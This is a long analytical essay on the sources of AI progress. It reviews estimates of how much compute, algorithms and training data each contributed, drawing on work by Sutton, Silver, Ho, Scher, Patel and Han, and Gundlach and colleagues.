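People who agree that models need more experience disagree about how models should use recorded human knowledge. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), one of the founders of modern RL, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform the alternatives by a large margin. Researchers tend to assume that their computing power will stay fixed, so they build in what people know about chess or speech. Then computing gets cheaper, and a simpler method overtakes theirs. Sutton identifies search and learning as the methods that make the best use of more compute. On this account, progress is limited by computation, which keeps getting cheaper. Language models fit this account only partly, because pretraining is a general method that improves with compute, but nearly everything it learns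 from was written by people.

In the same year, the computer scientist Jeff Clune went further and proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would automatically search for network architectures and learning algorithms and generate environments to learn in. His precedent is evolution, which produced both brains and the conditions that shaped them. On this view, human design effort is the scarce input, and an outer search replaces it but might need an enormous amount of compute. Generating environments would resolve Ngo's worry only if the generator found the right ones often enough, and under the hard paths hypothesis most of what it made would be useless for the purpose.

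In 2025, Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, argued that high-quality human data is running out in mathematics, coding and science, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems or inventions. They think AI lacks data that improves as the learner improves. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by practising with a program that checks proofs.

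Silver and Sutton want four changes. An agent should live in one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations. It should act through computers, sensors and instruments as well as through dialogue. It should plan by predicting what its actions will cause, in whatever internal language works best. And its rewards should come from the actual effects of its actions, whereas today they often come from an expert who judges an answer without trying it. A fitness assistant might earn reward from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the user's satisfaction might adjust how much each counts.

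Silver and Sutton think reward signals are plentiful, and give profits, exam results, error rates and crop yields as examples. They also cite an argument that one simple reward might be enough to produce broad intelligence if the environment is complex enough that earning it takes many different skills. This is about as strong a form of the easy paths hypothesis as anyone has proposed. Silver and Sutton accept Ngo's point about games. RL systems mastered Go, poker and StarCraft, they write, but never progressed from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones.

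AlphaProof had a favourable environment, because a proof checker gives almost immediate, reliable feedback. A restaurant's profit is much harder to learn from, because it arrives once a month and depends on the weather. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical experience takes time, and suggest that this may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself. Their essay also partly supports the view that algorithms are missing, since they say that today's technology is a sufficient foundation "with appropriately chosen algorithms" and ask for better ways to explore, to model the world, and to estimate the value of an unfinished plan.

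Shunyu Yao, who has worked on practice environments for online shopping and software repair, gives human text a much larger role. In *The Second Half* (2025), he says that RL has finally begun to generalise, thanks to a recipe that uses language and reasoning. BestHub's *Why Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, a summary of his position, divides an RL agent into an algorithm, an environment and a prior, which is what the agent knows before it starts and comes from language pretraining. Yao says in BestHub's *How Shunyu Yao is Shaping the Second Half of AI with Agents* that if pretraining already contains everything, RL just activates the abilities that are there.

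Yao thinks AI now has a working recipe but is short of good problem definitions, which set out what to train AI to do and how to measure whether it has made real progress. Ngo asked a similar question in 2020 about a field with plenty of compute and strong algorithms. Yao differs in thinking that pretraining has already made it much easier to get from a task to a general skill.

For now, the evidence favours treating text as a foundation. AlphaZero learned chess and Go without human games, but both are closed systems with exact rules. On more open problems, AlphaProof began with human proofs and DeepSeek's model began with human text. The claim that imitation has a ceiling could still be true, since a model can start from text and then learn from a proof checker what no text contains. Silver and Sutton themselves speak of building on today's foundations. Silver said in a lecture, reported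 by Physics World, that giving an AI the knowledge people already have doesn't answer the deepest question, which is how it can learn for itself. Answering that question is a reasonable scientific goal, but the quickest way to build a capable system may be to start from human knowledge and leave the question for later.

### More attempts, more tasks and more worlds

"More experience" can mean several different things, and the difference affects what a laboratory should buy. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, define an environment as a set of executable rules:

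E = (S, A, T, O, Ω, Y)

S is the set of states the world can be in, A is the set of available actions, and T is the rule for how actions change the state. O is the set of possible observations, Ω is the rule for what the agent sees in each state, and Y is the feedback, such as a score or a test result. A task within E consists of a goal, constraints, a starting situation and a check for success. An attempt is the record of the agent's observations, actions and feedback.

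Zhang and colleagues think that more attempts mainly improve a model's skill at familiar tasks, that more tasks help it generalise within one set of rules, and that only more worlds train it to cope when the rules change. For a model that practises filing expenses, more attempts could mean filing the same hotel bill a thousand times. More tasks would add train tickets, foreign currencies and a claim with a missing receipt, all in the same program. More worlds would add other programs, including one that locks a claim after submission and one that reports errors only the next day.

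Their goal is to train an agent to get the highest average result across many environments. The agent has a policy (its way of choosing actions) and an update rule (its way of learning from what happens). Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has the same form, but it covers all computable environments rather than a collection that engineers can build. The update rule is the important part because a fixed policy can be enough in one environment, but an agent that keeps meeting environments with new rules has to get better at working those rules out.

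To measure how much one familiar environment, E₀, differs from the rest, the paper defines:

Δ = average over E of |V(E) − V(E₀)|

V(E) is how well the agent does in environment E after a fixed number of steps to adapt. Suppose it completes 80% of tasks in its usual expense program, 60% in a second program and 100% in a third. Across the two new programs, the average difference from the usual one is zero, because the loss and the gain cancel. The average absolute difference is 20 percentage points, which shows that the agent's results in its usual program were a poor predictor of its results in either new one.

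A large Δ means that training in one world differs from training for many, but it doesn't show that building more worlds is the most efficient remedy. A better learning algorithm might also adapt to the second program within the allowed steps, and the position paper doesn't compare the two approaches.

The boundary between a task and an environment is also less sharp than the notation suggests. Zhang and colleagues count a change in the starting situation as a new task, and say that two environments differ for the agent if some way of probing them produces different observations. A new code repository in the bug-repair exercise could be both a new task and a new environment, because its files change the starting situation and the same command now prints something different. They settle hard cases by asking what a method mainly delivers, and count it as a new environment only if it can run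 repeatedly under changed rules. By that standard, much of what people call "more environments" consists of more tasks.

More tasks may be enough for many products. Zhang and colleagues largely agree with critics who say that an agent working under stable rules can specialise, and they limit their claim to agents that must adapt when rules change. For example, a company that uses one expense program can reasonably pay for a thousand more practice claims in it, but a general learner also has to handle the program that the company buys next year.

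Engineers can write code that generates new environments. They can rerun the same environment exactly, change one rule at a time and test whether the feedback is correct. These environments tend to be bare, so a language model can fill them with products, emails and characters, though this adds content without changing the rules. The other method is to use a learned world model, which produces an interactive environment from a written description. One of Ngo's readers suggested something similar in 2020, in which an RL agent would play a text adventure that GPT-3 made up as it went along. A world model can cover far more kinds of situation than hand-written code, but it is harder to check, and an agent that practises in one may learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

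## What the historical record attributes to algorithms, data and compute

Researchers have published enough models since 2012 to allow a rough statistical estimate of what produced the gains so far. Compute produced most of the gains in language models up to 2023. Researchers usually call the rest "algorithmic progress", but "software progress" is more accurate because the rest includes gains from better data.

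### How the studies work

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. A year later, its improved methods reach the same score with 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so the compute-equivalent gain is 4. If it then trains a new model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that model's effective compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount the old methods would have needed to match it. Effective compute has grown twelvefold, threefold from more training compute and fourfold from everything else.

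Outsiders can't run that comparison inside each laboratory, so they infer it. They collect published models, note each one's performance, training compute and release date, and fit an equation such as:

performance = k × ln(compute) + g × year + constant

Here k is how much performance rises with compute, and g is how much it rises each year at fixed compute. Waiting a year therefore improves performance as much as multiplying compute by e^(g/k), and this factor is the estimate of algorithmic progress. Some studies replace compute with network size and the amount of training data. In every version, g includes the effect of anything else that makes later models better.

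### Image recognition and language up to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied this method to more than a hundred systems that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. It found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. An earlier study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt 15 open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, halved only every 16 months. This kind of estimate depends heavily on the chosen level of accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the halving time is 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and less than one month at 88%, because the old methods could have reached a low accuracy with a little more compute but might never have reached a high one.

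A simple example puts numbers on the choice between sending chips or papers back to 2008. Suppose an old method gets 40% of photographs right. More compute alone would raise that to 50%, a new method alone to 55%, and both together to 80%. Compute adds 10 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, while the method adds 15 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, averages each contribution over both orders, so compute gets 17.5 points and the method 22.5.

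By this rule, algorithms produced between 25% and 71% of the improvement between pairs of well-known image systems. Epoch AI's summary of the study gives a rough overall split of 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% additional data. The most informative pair is AlexNet and the later ResNet-50, because both trained on the same 1.28 million photographs, so better pictures can't explain the improvement. Algorithms account for 65% of it, which is good evidence that new methods have mattered a great deal in at least one field.

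Language models are harder to analyse because their training text kept changing. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and another standard collection of text. In simplified form, they fitted:

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

L is the loss, N the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, Y the release date and Y₀ a reference date. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. a/α is the yearly growth rate of each weight's effectiveness, and b/β is the corresponding rate for each token. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates.

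The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with an uncertainty interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval for the yearly gain to between 1.5 and 64 times.

Compute still contributed more than algorithms. Between 2014 and 2023, the compute in the largest training runs grew about a million-fold, while the fitted trend implies a factor of 22,000 from algorithms. Using Shapley values, Ho and colleagues credit 60–95% of the performance gains to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms. The transformer alone accounts for a factor of about seven, with an interval from 3 to 46. The factor of 22,000 comes from extending the yearly trend over nine years. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain that large, or even one of 10,000, between any two models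 in their data, so the figure depends on an equation that nobody has tested over such a range.

### Newer and faster estimates

Anson Ho, the first author of that paper, collected later estimates in a 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI. Most of them are higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to deal with the short life of most tests. GPT-2 would score zero on a hard modern mathematics test, and a modern model would get nearly everything right on an old test of common sense, so no single test covers both. They therefore gave each model one number for capability, C, and each test one number for difficulty, D, and assumed:

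score = σ(α × (C − D))

σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when C equals D, and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. Because some models were scored on several tests, the researchers could use 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place all the models and tests on a single scale. They then compared capability with training compute and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year. A plain regression on the same data gave a factor of 20.

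Aaron Scher used a simpler method in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). For each of a series of scores on a combined benchmark index, Scher drew a line through the successive models that had reached that score with less compute than any before. On the median line, the compute required fell by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave nearly 60. These figures measure *catch-up*, the speed at which the compute needed to repeat an existing achievement falls. Frontier progress, meaning how much further the best model would get at fixed compute, could well be slower, because a laboratory that is catching up can learn from the leader's model. Frontier progress matters for whether AI research could speed itself up, while catch-up affects how quickly a capability spreads.

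Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker also produced an estimate in 2025, which appears in Epoch's table along with the others:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2–50× |
| Scher | Mostly pretraining | 16× median; 20× as an overall guess | 2–200× for the guess |
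| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2–40× |
| Anson Ho's own guess for Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2–50× |

The ranges for the two guesses are 80% intervals, and the others are 95% intervals. Ho doubts it's a coincidence that several methods point to rapid gains. That is reasonable, but the methods have a lot in common. Ho led two of the studies, and Scher took training compute from Epoch's database, so an error in the database would affect more than one row.

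*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the eight-month halving alongside two similar figures. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year, and the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, suggest about 3×. The similarity may be partly luck, because the price of a model and the compute used to train it can fall for different reasons.

### Why the ranges are so wide

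Companies with the best models often keep their training compute secret, which leaves few models to fit. The 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues needs a value for k, the effect of compute on capability, from models that differ only in compute. They had three usable families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. Using Llama 2 to estimate k gives progress of 4× a year, while using Llama 3.1 gives 20×. They don't know why Llama 3.1 differs so much and had no strong reason to leave it out. Because the yearly gain is e^(g/k), a modest error in k changes the estimated gain a lot.

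Lines fitted to a few points are even less stable. Scher's individual lines range from about 2× to 30,000× a year. A critic in the comments blamed two unusually inefficient models, but withdrew the claim when Scher removed both and the weighted average fell only from 57× to 44×. The median stayed at 16×, which makes it more reliable than the average. Ho's essay gives a more extreme example: GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, the total would be 5¹², or about 240 million×.

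Most of the fitted equations also assume that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can bias estimates of algorithmic progress. Laboratories decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small trials. If those with the best methods also train on the most data, the equation attributes some of the methods' effect to data, and the estimate comes out too low. In one simulation of this case, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5%. If laboratories with excellent methods use less data because they can win without much of it, the estimate comes out too high, and the same true rate appeared as 93%.

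Whitfill also made a rough guess at the size of the 2024 paper's error. β, which determines how fast the loss falls as data grows, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the paper's fit. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so a value nine times too small would make the rate nine times too large. If that correction applied to the whole rate, 3× a year would shrink to about 1.13×, and the compute needed for a given result would halve every six years instead of every eight months.

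That correction is probably too large. The controlled experiments allow for a floor that the loss can't go below, however large the model, but the 2024 paper's main equation leaves it out. Omitting the floor makes both more data and the passage of time appear to reduce the loss by a smaller percentage. Dividing b by β roughly cancels these two distortions, and Ho and colleagues found that including the floor made little difference to their halving times. Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The bias could still be large, and its direction is unknown. Ho accepts in the essay that the objection is potentially devastating.

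There is also little public data on *post-training*, which covers everything after pretraining, including RL. Epoch's table has only rough figures for it, such as a tenfold gain from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests, and an informal estimate of 3× a year that Anthropic gave without explanation. This gap is serious here because graded tasks and environments mostly enter during post-training, so a study of pretraining up to 2023 can't show how much they contributed.

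Finally, laboratories can train their models for the tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this in 2025 by comparing tests whose results leading laboratories had publicized with tests whose results they hadn't. Models looked 0.12 capability units better on the publicized ones, while the frontier advances by about 0.55 units a year. A difference of that size could easily be chance. The check does little to rule out the broader problem that both kinds of test may favour skills that are easy to score.

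### What the unexplained part contains

Three companies could each match last year's best bug-repair model with half the compute, but in different ways. One might find a better optimiser, another might remove thousands of wrong fixes from its training text, and the third might use *distillation*, which means training a small model to copy the outputs of a larger one. The three new models would be at the same point on a chart of score against compute and date. Under the fitted equation, all three gains count as algorithmic progress, although only the first company has a better algorithm for learning from experience.

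The historical record doesn't cleanly separate the contribution of algorithms from that of data, so it can't settle which one is holding AI back. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that their equation can't distinguish better text from better use of the same text. They count more text as scaling, but any improvement in its quality as algorithmic progress. Between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, they attribute 57% of the improvement to larger networks, 36% to more text and about 7% to greater efficiency, which includes any gains from better text.

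The paper divides efficiency into a part for weights and a part for data, and the data part is usually much larger. This doesn't show that the text got better, because a network that learned more from each page would produce the same result. The division is also unstable. Ho's essay reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of the efficiency to weights instead.

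Ho illustrates the problem by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient. Yet both are transformers that learn to predict text. DeepSeek-V3 uses only part of its network for each token and has newer ways of handling attention and word order, but Ho finds it hard to believe that changes like these explain a millionfold gain.

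The comparison is a good reason to distrust the label, but it doesn't prove that data caused the gain. A million-fold gain over six years could come from about 145 independent improvements of 10% each, or two a month, which is roughly the kind of progress Hanson expected. Two designs can look alike and still differ in many small ways. The size of the puzzle also depends on the assumed annual rate. Over the same six years, 3× a year gives a factor of about 730, which is much easier to believe, and 1.13× a year gives only about two.

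Ho thinks better data accounts for most of the gain, drawing on an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on largely unsorted web pages. They now filter and rewrite text, generate more of it with other models, and tailor it to the tasks they care about. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than a billion dollars. Ho adds that models kept improving in the year before the essay although training compute grew little, which better data would explain. These facts make the view plausible, but spending on data shows only that laboratories value it, not how much compute it saved.

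Distillation can produce large apparent gains by itself. DistilBERT, a small copy of the language model BERT, kept 97% of the original's ability and took about 3% of the compute to train. Counting only the small model's compute would show a gain of more than thirtyfold. But someone had to train BERT first, so the two together took about 103% of BERT's training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, so it inflates measures of catch-up in particular. It explains much less about how the first model reached that capability.

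When Ho and colleagues excluded models they believed to be distilled, their estimate rose from 5× a year to 6×, so known cases of distillation don't account for the speed. Unknown cases might, since laboratories often don't disclose how they trained a model. This possibility also weakens Ho's favourable check, which compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The two models used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on a broad exam of academic subjects, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year. A commenter on Scher's post pointed out that gpt-oss-20b may have learned from a larger model.

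Ho's other explanation is that a few design changes save more compute as models grow, so part of the measured progress comes from scaling up old ideas. In that case, the size of the gain depends on the direction of the comparison. In an earlier essay, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Ho asks whether researchers should scale old methods up to match new results or scale new methods down to match old ones, since the two factors may differ. Published models rarely allow either comparison. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers choose the compute or the algorithm themselves. Researchers can also separate algorithms from data this way, by training old and new designs on both old and new text.

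## Pretraining experiments that vary the model and the data separately

Ho drew on Beren Millidge's argument about data. In August 2025, Millidge proposed training old and new network designs on old and new text, using the same amount of compute. He expected the text to matter far more than the design. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published a small version of this test in September 2026, and their results mostly support his prediction. By then, researchers at MIT had traced most of the gain since 2012 to a single change of architecture.

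### Millidge's case for data

Millidge thinks forecasters should split AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, because most of what they call algorithmic progress comes from better data. From his experience, he could name few recent changes to training methods that had made a large difference. The main exceptions were RL on checkable tasks and "mid-training" (training on selected material after most of pretraining). Both depend heavily on having the right data.

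Millidge's best example is Qwen3, a family of Chinese models from 2025. Its architecture and training setup are practically identical to those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet it performs vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions, much of it generated by other models. Millidge likens Qwen3's training to drilling a child for an exam from birth, and Llama 2's to growing up in the jungle. He suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008 or the history of internet spam.

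Qwen3 was also trained on more text, which takes more compute, so ordinary scaling explains part of the difference. Millidge gives no measurements and says he is arguing from experience.

He also concluded, much like Patel, that models which need experts to cover one skill after another still lack a core ability to learn. This made him expect AGI somewhat later. A reader on LessWrong suggested instead that companies have built a process for finding valuable skills their models lack, creating the training material and adding it to the next run. This process might automate most jobs within about a decade, even if the models never learn as efficiently as a brain. The reader asked what it would cost to give every major occupation the same treatment as coding and mathematics, and whether models were generalising further as they trained on more varied material. Measuring how much data contributed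 in the past doesn't answer either question.

### Seven recipes and seven text collections

Patel and Han took one published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings) and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The earliest recipe is GPT-2's, and the latest comes from OLMo 2, a fully open model. The earliest text collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a far larger web crawl, from which a trained classifier picked the pages most likely to improve a model.

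Loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different text, because some text is easier to predict. Patel and Han therefore scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They trained models at five levels of compute between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and at each level they looked for the best balance between network size and amount of text. They then calculated how much compute a newer combination needed to match the score that the 2019 combination reached with 10¹⁹ FLOP.

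Newer text cut the required compute by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by 3.7. Patel and Han describe this as 3.24 times more gain from data, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. But compute savings combine by multiplication, so it makes more sense to compare their logarithms:

ln 12.0 ≈ 2.48 and ln 3.7 ≈ 1.31, so data's share is 2.48 / (2.48 + 1.31) ≈ 65%

Recipes get the other 35%, and data's contribution is about 1.9 times as large.

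Text counts as "better" here partly because it resembles the tests. Models trained on the Pile, a collection with 22 sources that include medical papers, court opinions, patents and code, scored much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think that little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions written in ordinary web English. The Pile might have beaten OpenWebText on a test of legal or medical knowledge. This dependence on the test fits Millidge's point about drilling for the exam, and it means the factor of 12.0 isn't a general measure of how much more a model learns from modern text.

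The figure for recipes is also uncertain. GPT-NeoX's recipe beat GPT-2's at every level of compute except the highest, where it did worse, possibly because of noise in the tests. Patel and Han couldn't search every training setting for every recipe, and they expect the true uncertainty to be larger than their error bars.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which Byrnes wrote before this experiment, contains a rough estimate that supports the same conclusion. Nanochat, a small open training project, can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving combines 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8× from better text. He chose these numbers to show that his account was plausible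 and didn't run ablations to test them, so the estimate adds only a little support.

### Why the two gains don't multiply

If the savings from text and recipes were independent, changing both would cut compute by a factor of about 44 (12.0 × 3.7). Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 11 to 20. Even the low ends of the two separate estimates multiply to 26, which is above that range, so the error bars don't easily explain the difference.

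Yet Patel and Han also report that the recipe and the text have mostly independent effects on test scores. They trained all 49 combinations at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a formula that adds points for the recipe to points for the text explains 88% of the variation in scores. Adding points is equivalent to multiplying compute savings only if a tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points everywhere. This is unlikely, because very small models probably score close to guessing on these tests. For a joint gain of 44, the 2025 combination would have to match the 2019 one with only 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, near the bottom of the range they tested.

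The 88% figure describes the whole grid, but the joint gain depends only on the oldest and newest pairs, so the model and data could still interact in those pairs. Patel and Han also trained each combination only once.

Newer recipes may also help less at low compute. The 2025 recipe saves only a further factor of about 1.25 once a model has the 2025 text, while the new text still saves a factor of about 4 once a model has the 2025 recipe. Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value does, gives data about 72% of the joint logarithmic gain and recipes about 28%. Data contributes more in either order, but multiplying the savings from each change made alone would overstate the total gain threefold.

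Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research hardly mattered. As networks grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and chips spend too long waiting for one another. They think much of the value of model research comes from removing these obstacles so that developers can use more compute. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one high-end chip can do in about eight hours, captures little of this value. It also leaves out improvements in tokenisers, long contexts and the cost of running a finished model, as well as expert-written data, synthetic data and RL. Patel and Han credit RL with much of the progress of the previous two years.

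### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues had inferred for 2012 to 2023. They took a transformer with 3.6 million weights and replaced its modern components with older ones. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal signals at a steady size reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, a better optimiser by 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

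Together, these changes saved much less compute than their separate effects suggested. The baseline was an LSTM, a network that reads tokens in order while keeping a running memory, and that dominated language modelling before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that a modern transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the measured factor was 7.9. Four of the changes made after the first transformers should have cut compute by a factor of 3.55, but they cut it by 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so the swap exaggerates how much the modern engine improved the car.

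A total of 7.9 is far below 22,000. They propose, as Ho later did, that some improvements are *scale-dependent*. The compute-equivalent gain is then a function f(C), where the new method needs C / f(C) FLOP to match the old method's performance with C FLOP.

To measure this function, they trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and fitted:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is their estimate of the lowest possible value of the loss L, and A and α are constants for each kind of network. The exponent α, which determines how fast the loss falls with compute, is 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. Setting the two losses equal and solving for compute shows that the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the advantage about 1.9 times larger. An advantage of 8× at 10¹⁶ FLOP would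 grow to several hundred times at 10²² FLOP without any change to the transformer.

Early transformers have an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern 0.093, so the later components save roughly the same small factor at any scale.

The other large, scale-dependent change corrected how developers divide compute between bigger networks and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule under which developers with ten times as much compute should use 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that both should grow about equally, by 3.2 times each. The mistake wasted little compute in small runs but a lot in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues correctly count the correction as algorithmic, though following it meant using more text.

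For the compute typical of a notable model in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their reconstruction is:

| Change | Factor | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Better balance of weights and text | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | about 2.6 | 0.95 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 8.12 | 100% |

The first two rows account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The last row includes a factor of 2 for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of their network for each token. The earlier estimate of 22,000 is still about 6.5 times the total of 3,360.

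The total is very uncertain. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million weights, and the calculation extends the fitted line by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the fit held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho questions the extrapolation because the pattern of scale-dependence might itself change with scale. LSTMs may also have performed worse for lack of tuning, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. The factor of 3.7 comes from a calculation rather than a training experiment, and it assumes that developers followed the 2020 rule.

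The finding that the two changes dominate is more reliable, because they accounted for most of the gain in every sensitivity test. It may even be too conservative. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies of mixture-of-experts models, which found gains of 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with compute. Their estimates differ widely, but both suggest that a fixed factor of 2 is too low.

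When an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, the measured yearly rate of algorithmic progress can be high even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a company built mixture-of-experts transformers of the same design every year, each with more compute than the last, its algorithms would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, and not at all compared with ordinary transformers. Using the paper's earlier figures, Forethought estimates that the algorithmic gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold at the compute developers actually used, but would have been 155-fold if they had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Much of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas could be the transformer, introduced in 2017, becoming more valuable as compute grew.

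### Where the two experiments agree

The two experiments seem to give opposite answers, but they ask different questions:

| | Patel and Han | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2019–2025 | 2012–2023 |
| Starting point | GPT-2, already a transformer | LSTM |
| Measure | Scores on ten easy tests | Loss on held-out text |
| Compute tested | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP | About 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, extrapolated to 10²² |
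| Text | Seven collections | One collection |

Patel and Han's design leaves out both of the changes that dominate Gundlach and colleagues' study. GPT-2 already has the transformer, and even the 2019 recipe benefits from the 2022 correction because Patel and Han chose the best network size for every recipe at every level of compute. The remaining savings are small in both studies. All the later changes to recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 in Patel and Han's experiment. Four of them reduced it by a factor of 1.33 in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment, or 2.7 when comparing individual training runs instead of fitted lines.

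Gundlach and colleagues barely test data. They trained all their models on the same web text. They took their figure for better data, a factor of at most 3, from other studies and left it out of their total because they considered it too uncertain. An earlier version of the paper left only a threefold gap to explain, and a LessWrong reader pointed out that a naive reading would limit data's contribution to a factor of 3 over 11 years. Fogelson replied that the paper makes no such claim. It measures loss, and the connection between loss and success on useful tasks is poorly understood. Two models could predict random web pages equally well, and one could still do far better on a chemistry exam because it was trained on more chemistry.

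Since the transformer arrived, better text has probably saved more compute than better designs, at least in small models, but the transformer itself probably mattered more than any later change to text or design. This gives some support to people who think an algorithm is missing, because a single invention can be worth more than years of refinement, and there could be another. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer, changes to the core learning algorithm have saved less than a factor of 10 in compute since 2018. He takes this as a sign that researchers quickly approach the limit of a given method, and that large gains require a different one. But one such invention in more than a decade is little evidence of how soon the next will come, and Hanson could fairly say that improving web text took a great many small insights.

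### What happens in larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated Patel and Han's full grid at a larger scale, but other experiments test parts of it. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) reports 64 training runs at Meta with networks of 1.3 to 8 billion weights and one or two trillion tokens. The largest runs took nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's and cost about $100,000 each. All the runs used the same text, so they isolate the effect of architecture.

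The main invention he tests, the *Canon layer*, lets each token directly use information from the three tokens before it. It increases the number of weights by about 0.1%. In networks with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, random variation between runs generally hid the benefit. With a trillion tokens or more, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them in every setting. In the largest networks, Canon layers reduced the number of tokens needed to reach a given score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, by about 30%, which is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4.

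So an experiment as small as Patel and Han's can miss a real improvement in architecture. Easy tests can also hide differences between architectures. Allen-Zhu found that some architectures that use less compute than the transformer match or beat it on standard tests, but can't reliably find a birth year stated in the previous 500 tokens. Both results suggest that the factor of 3.7 for recipes is too low.

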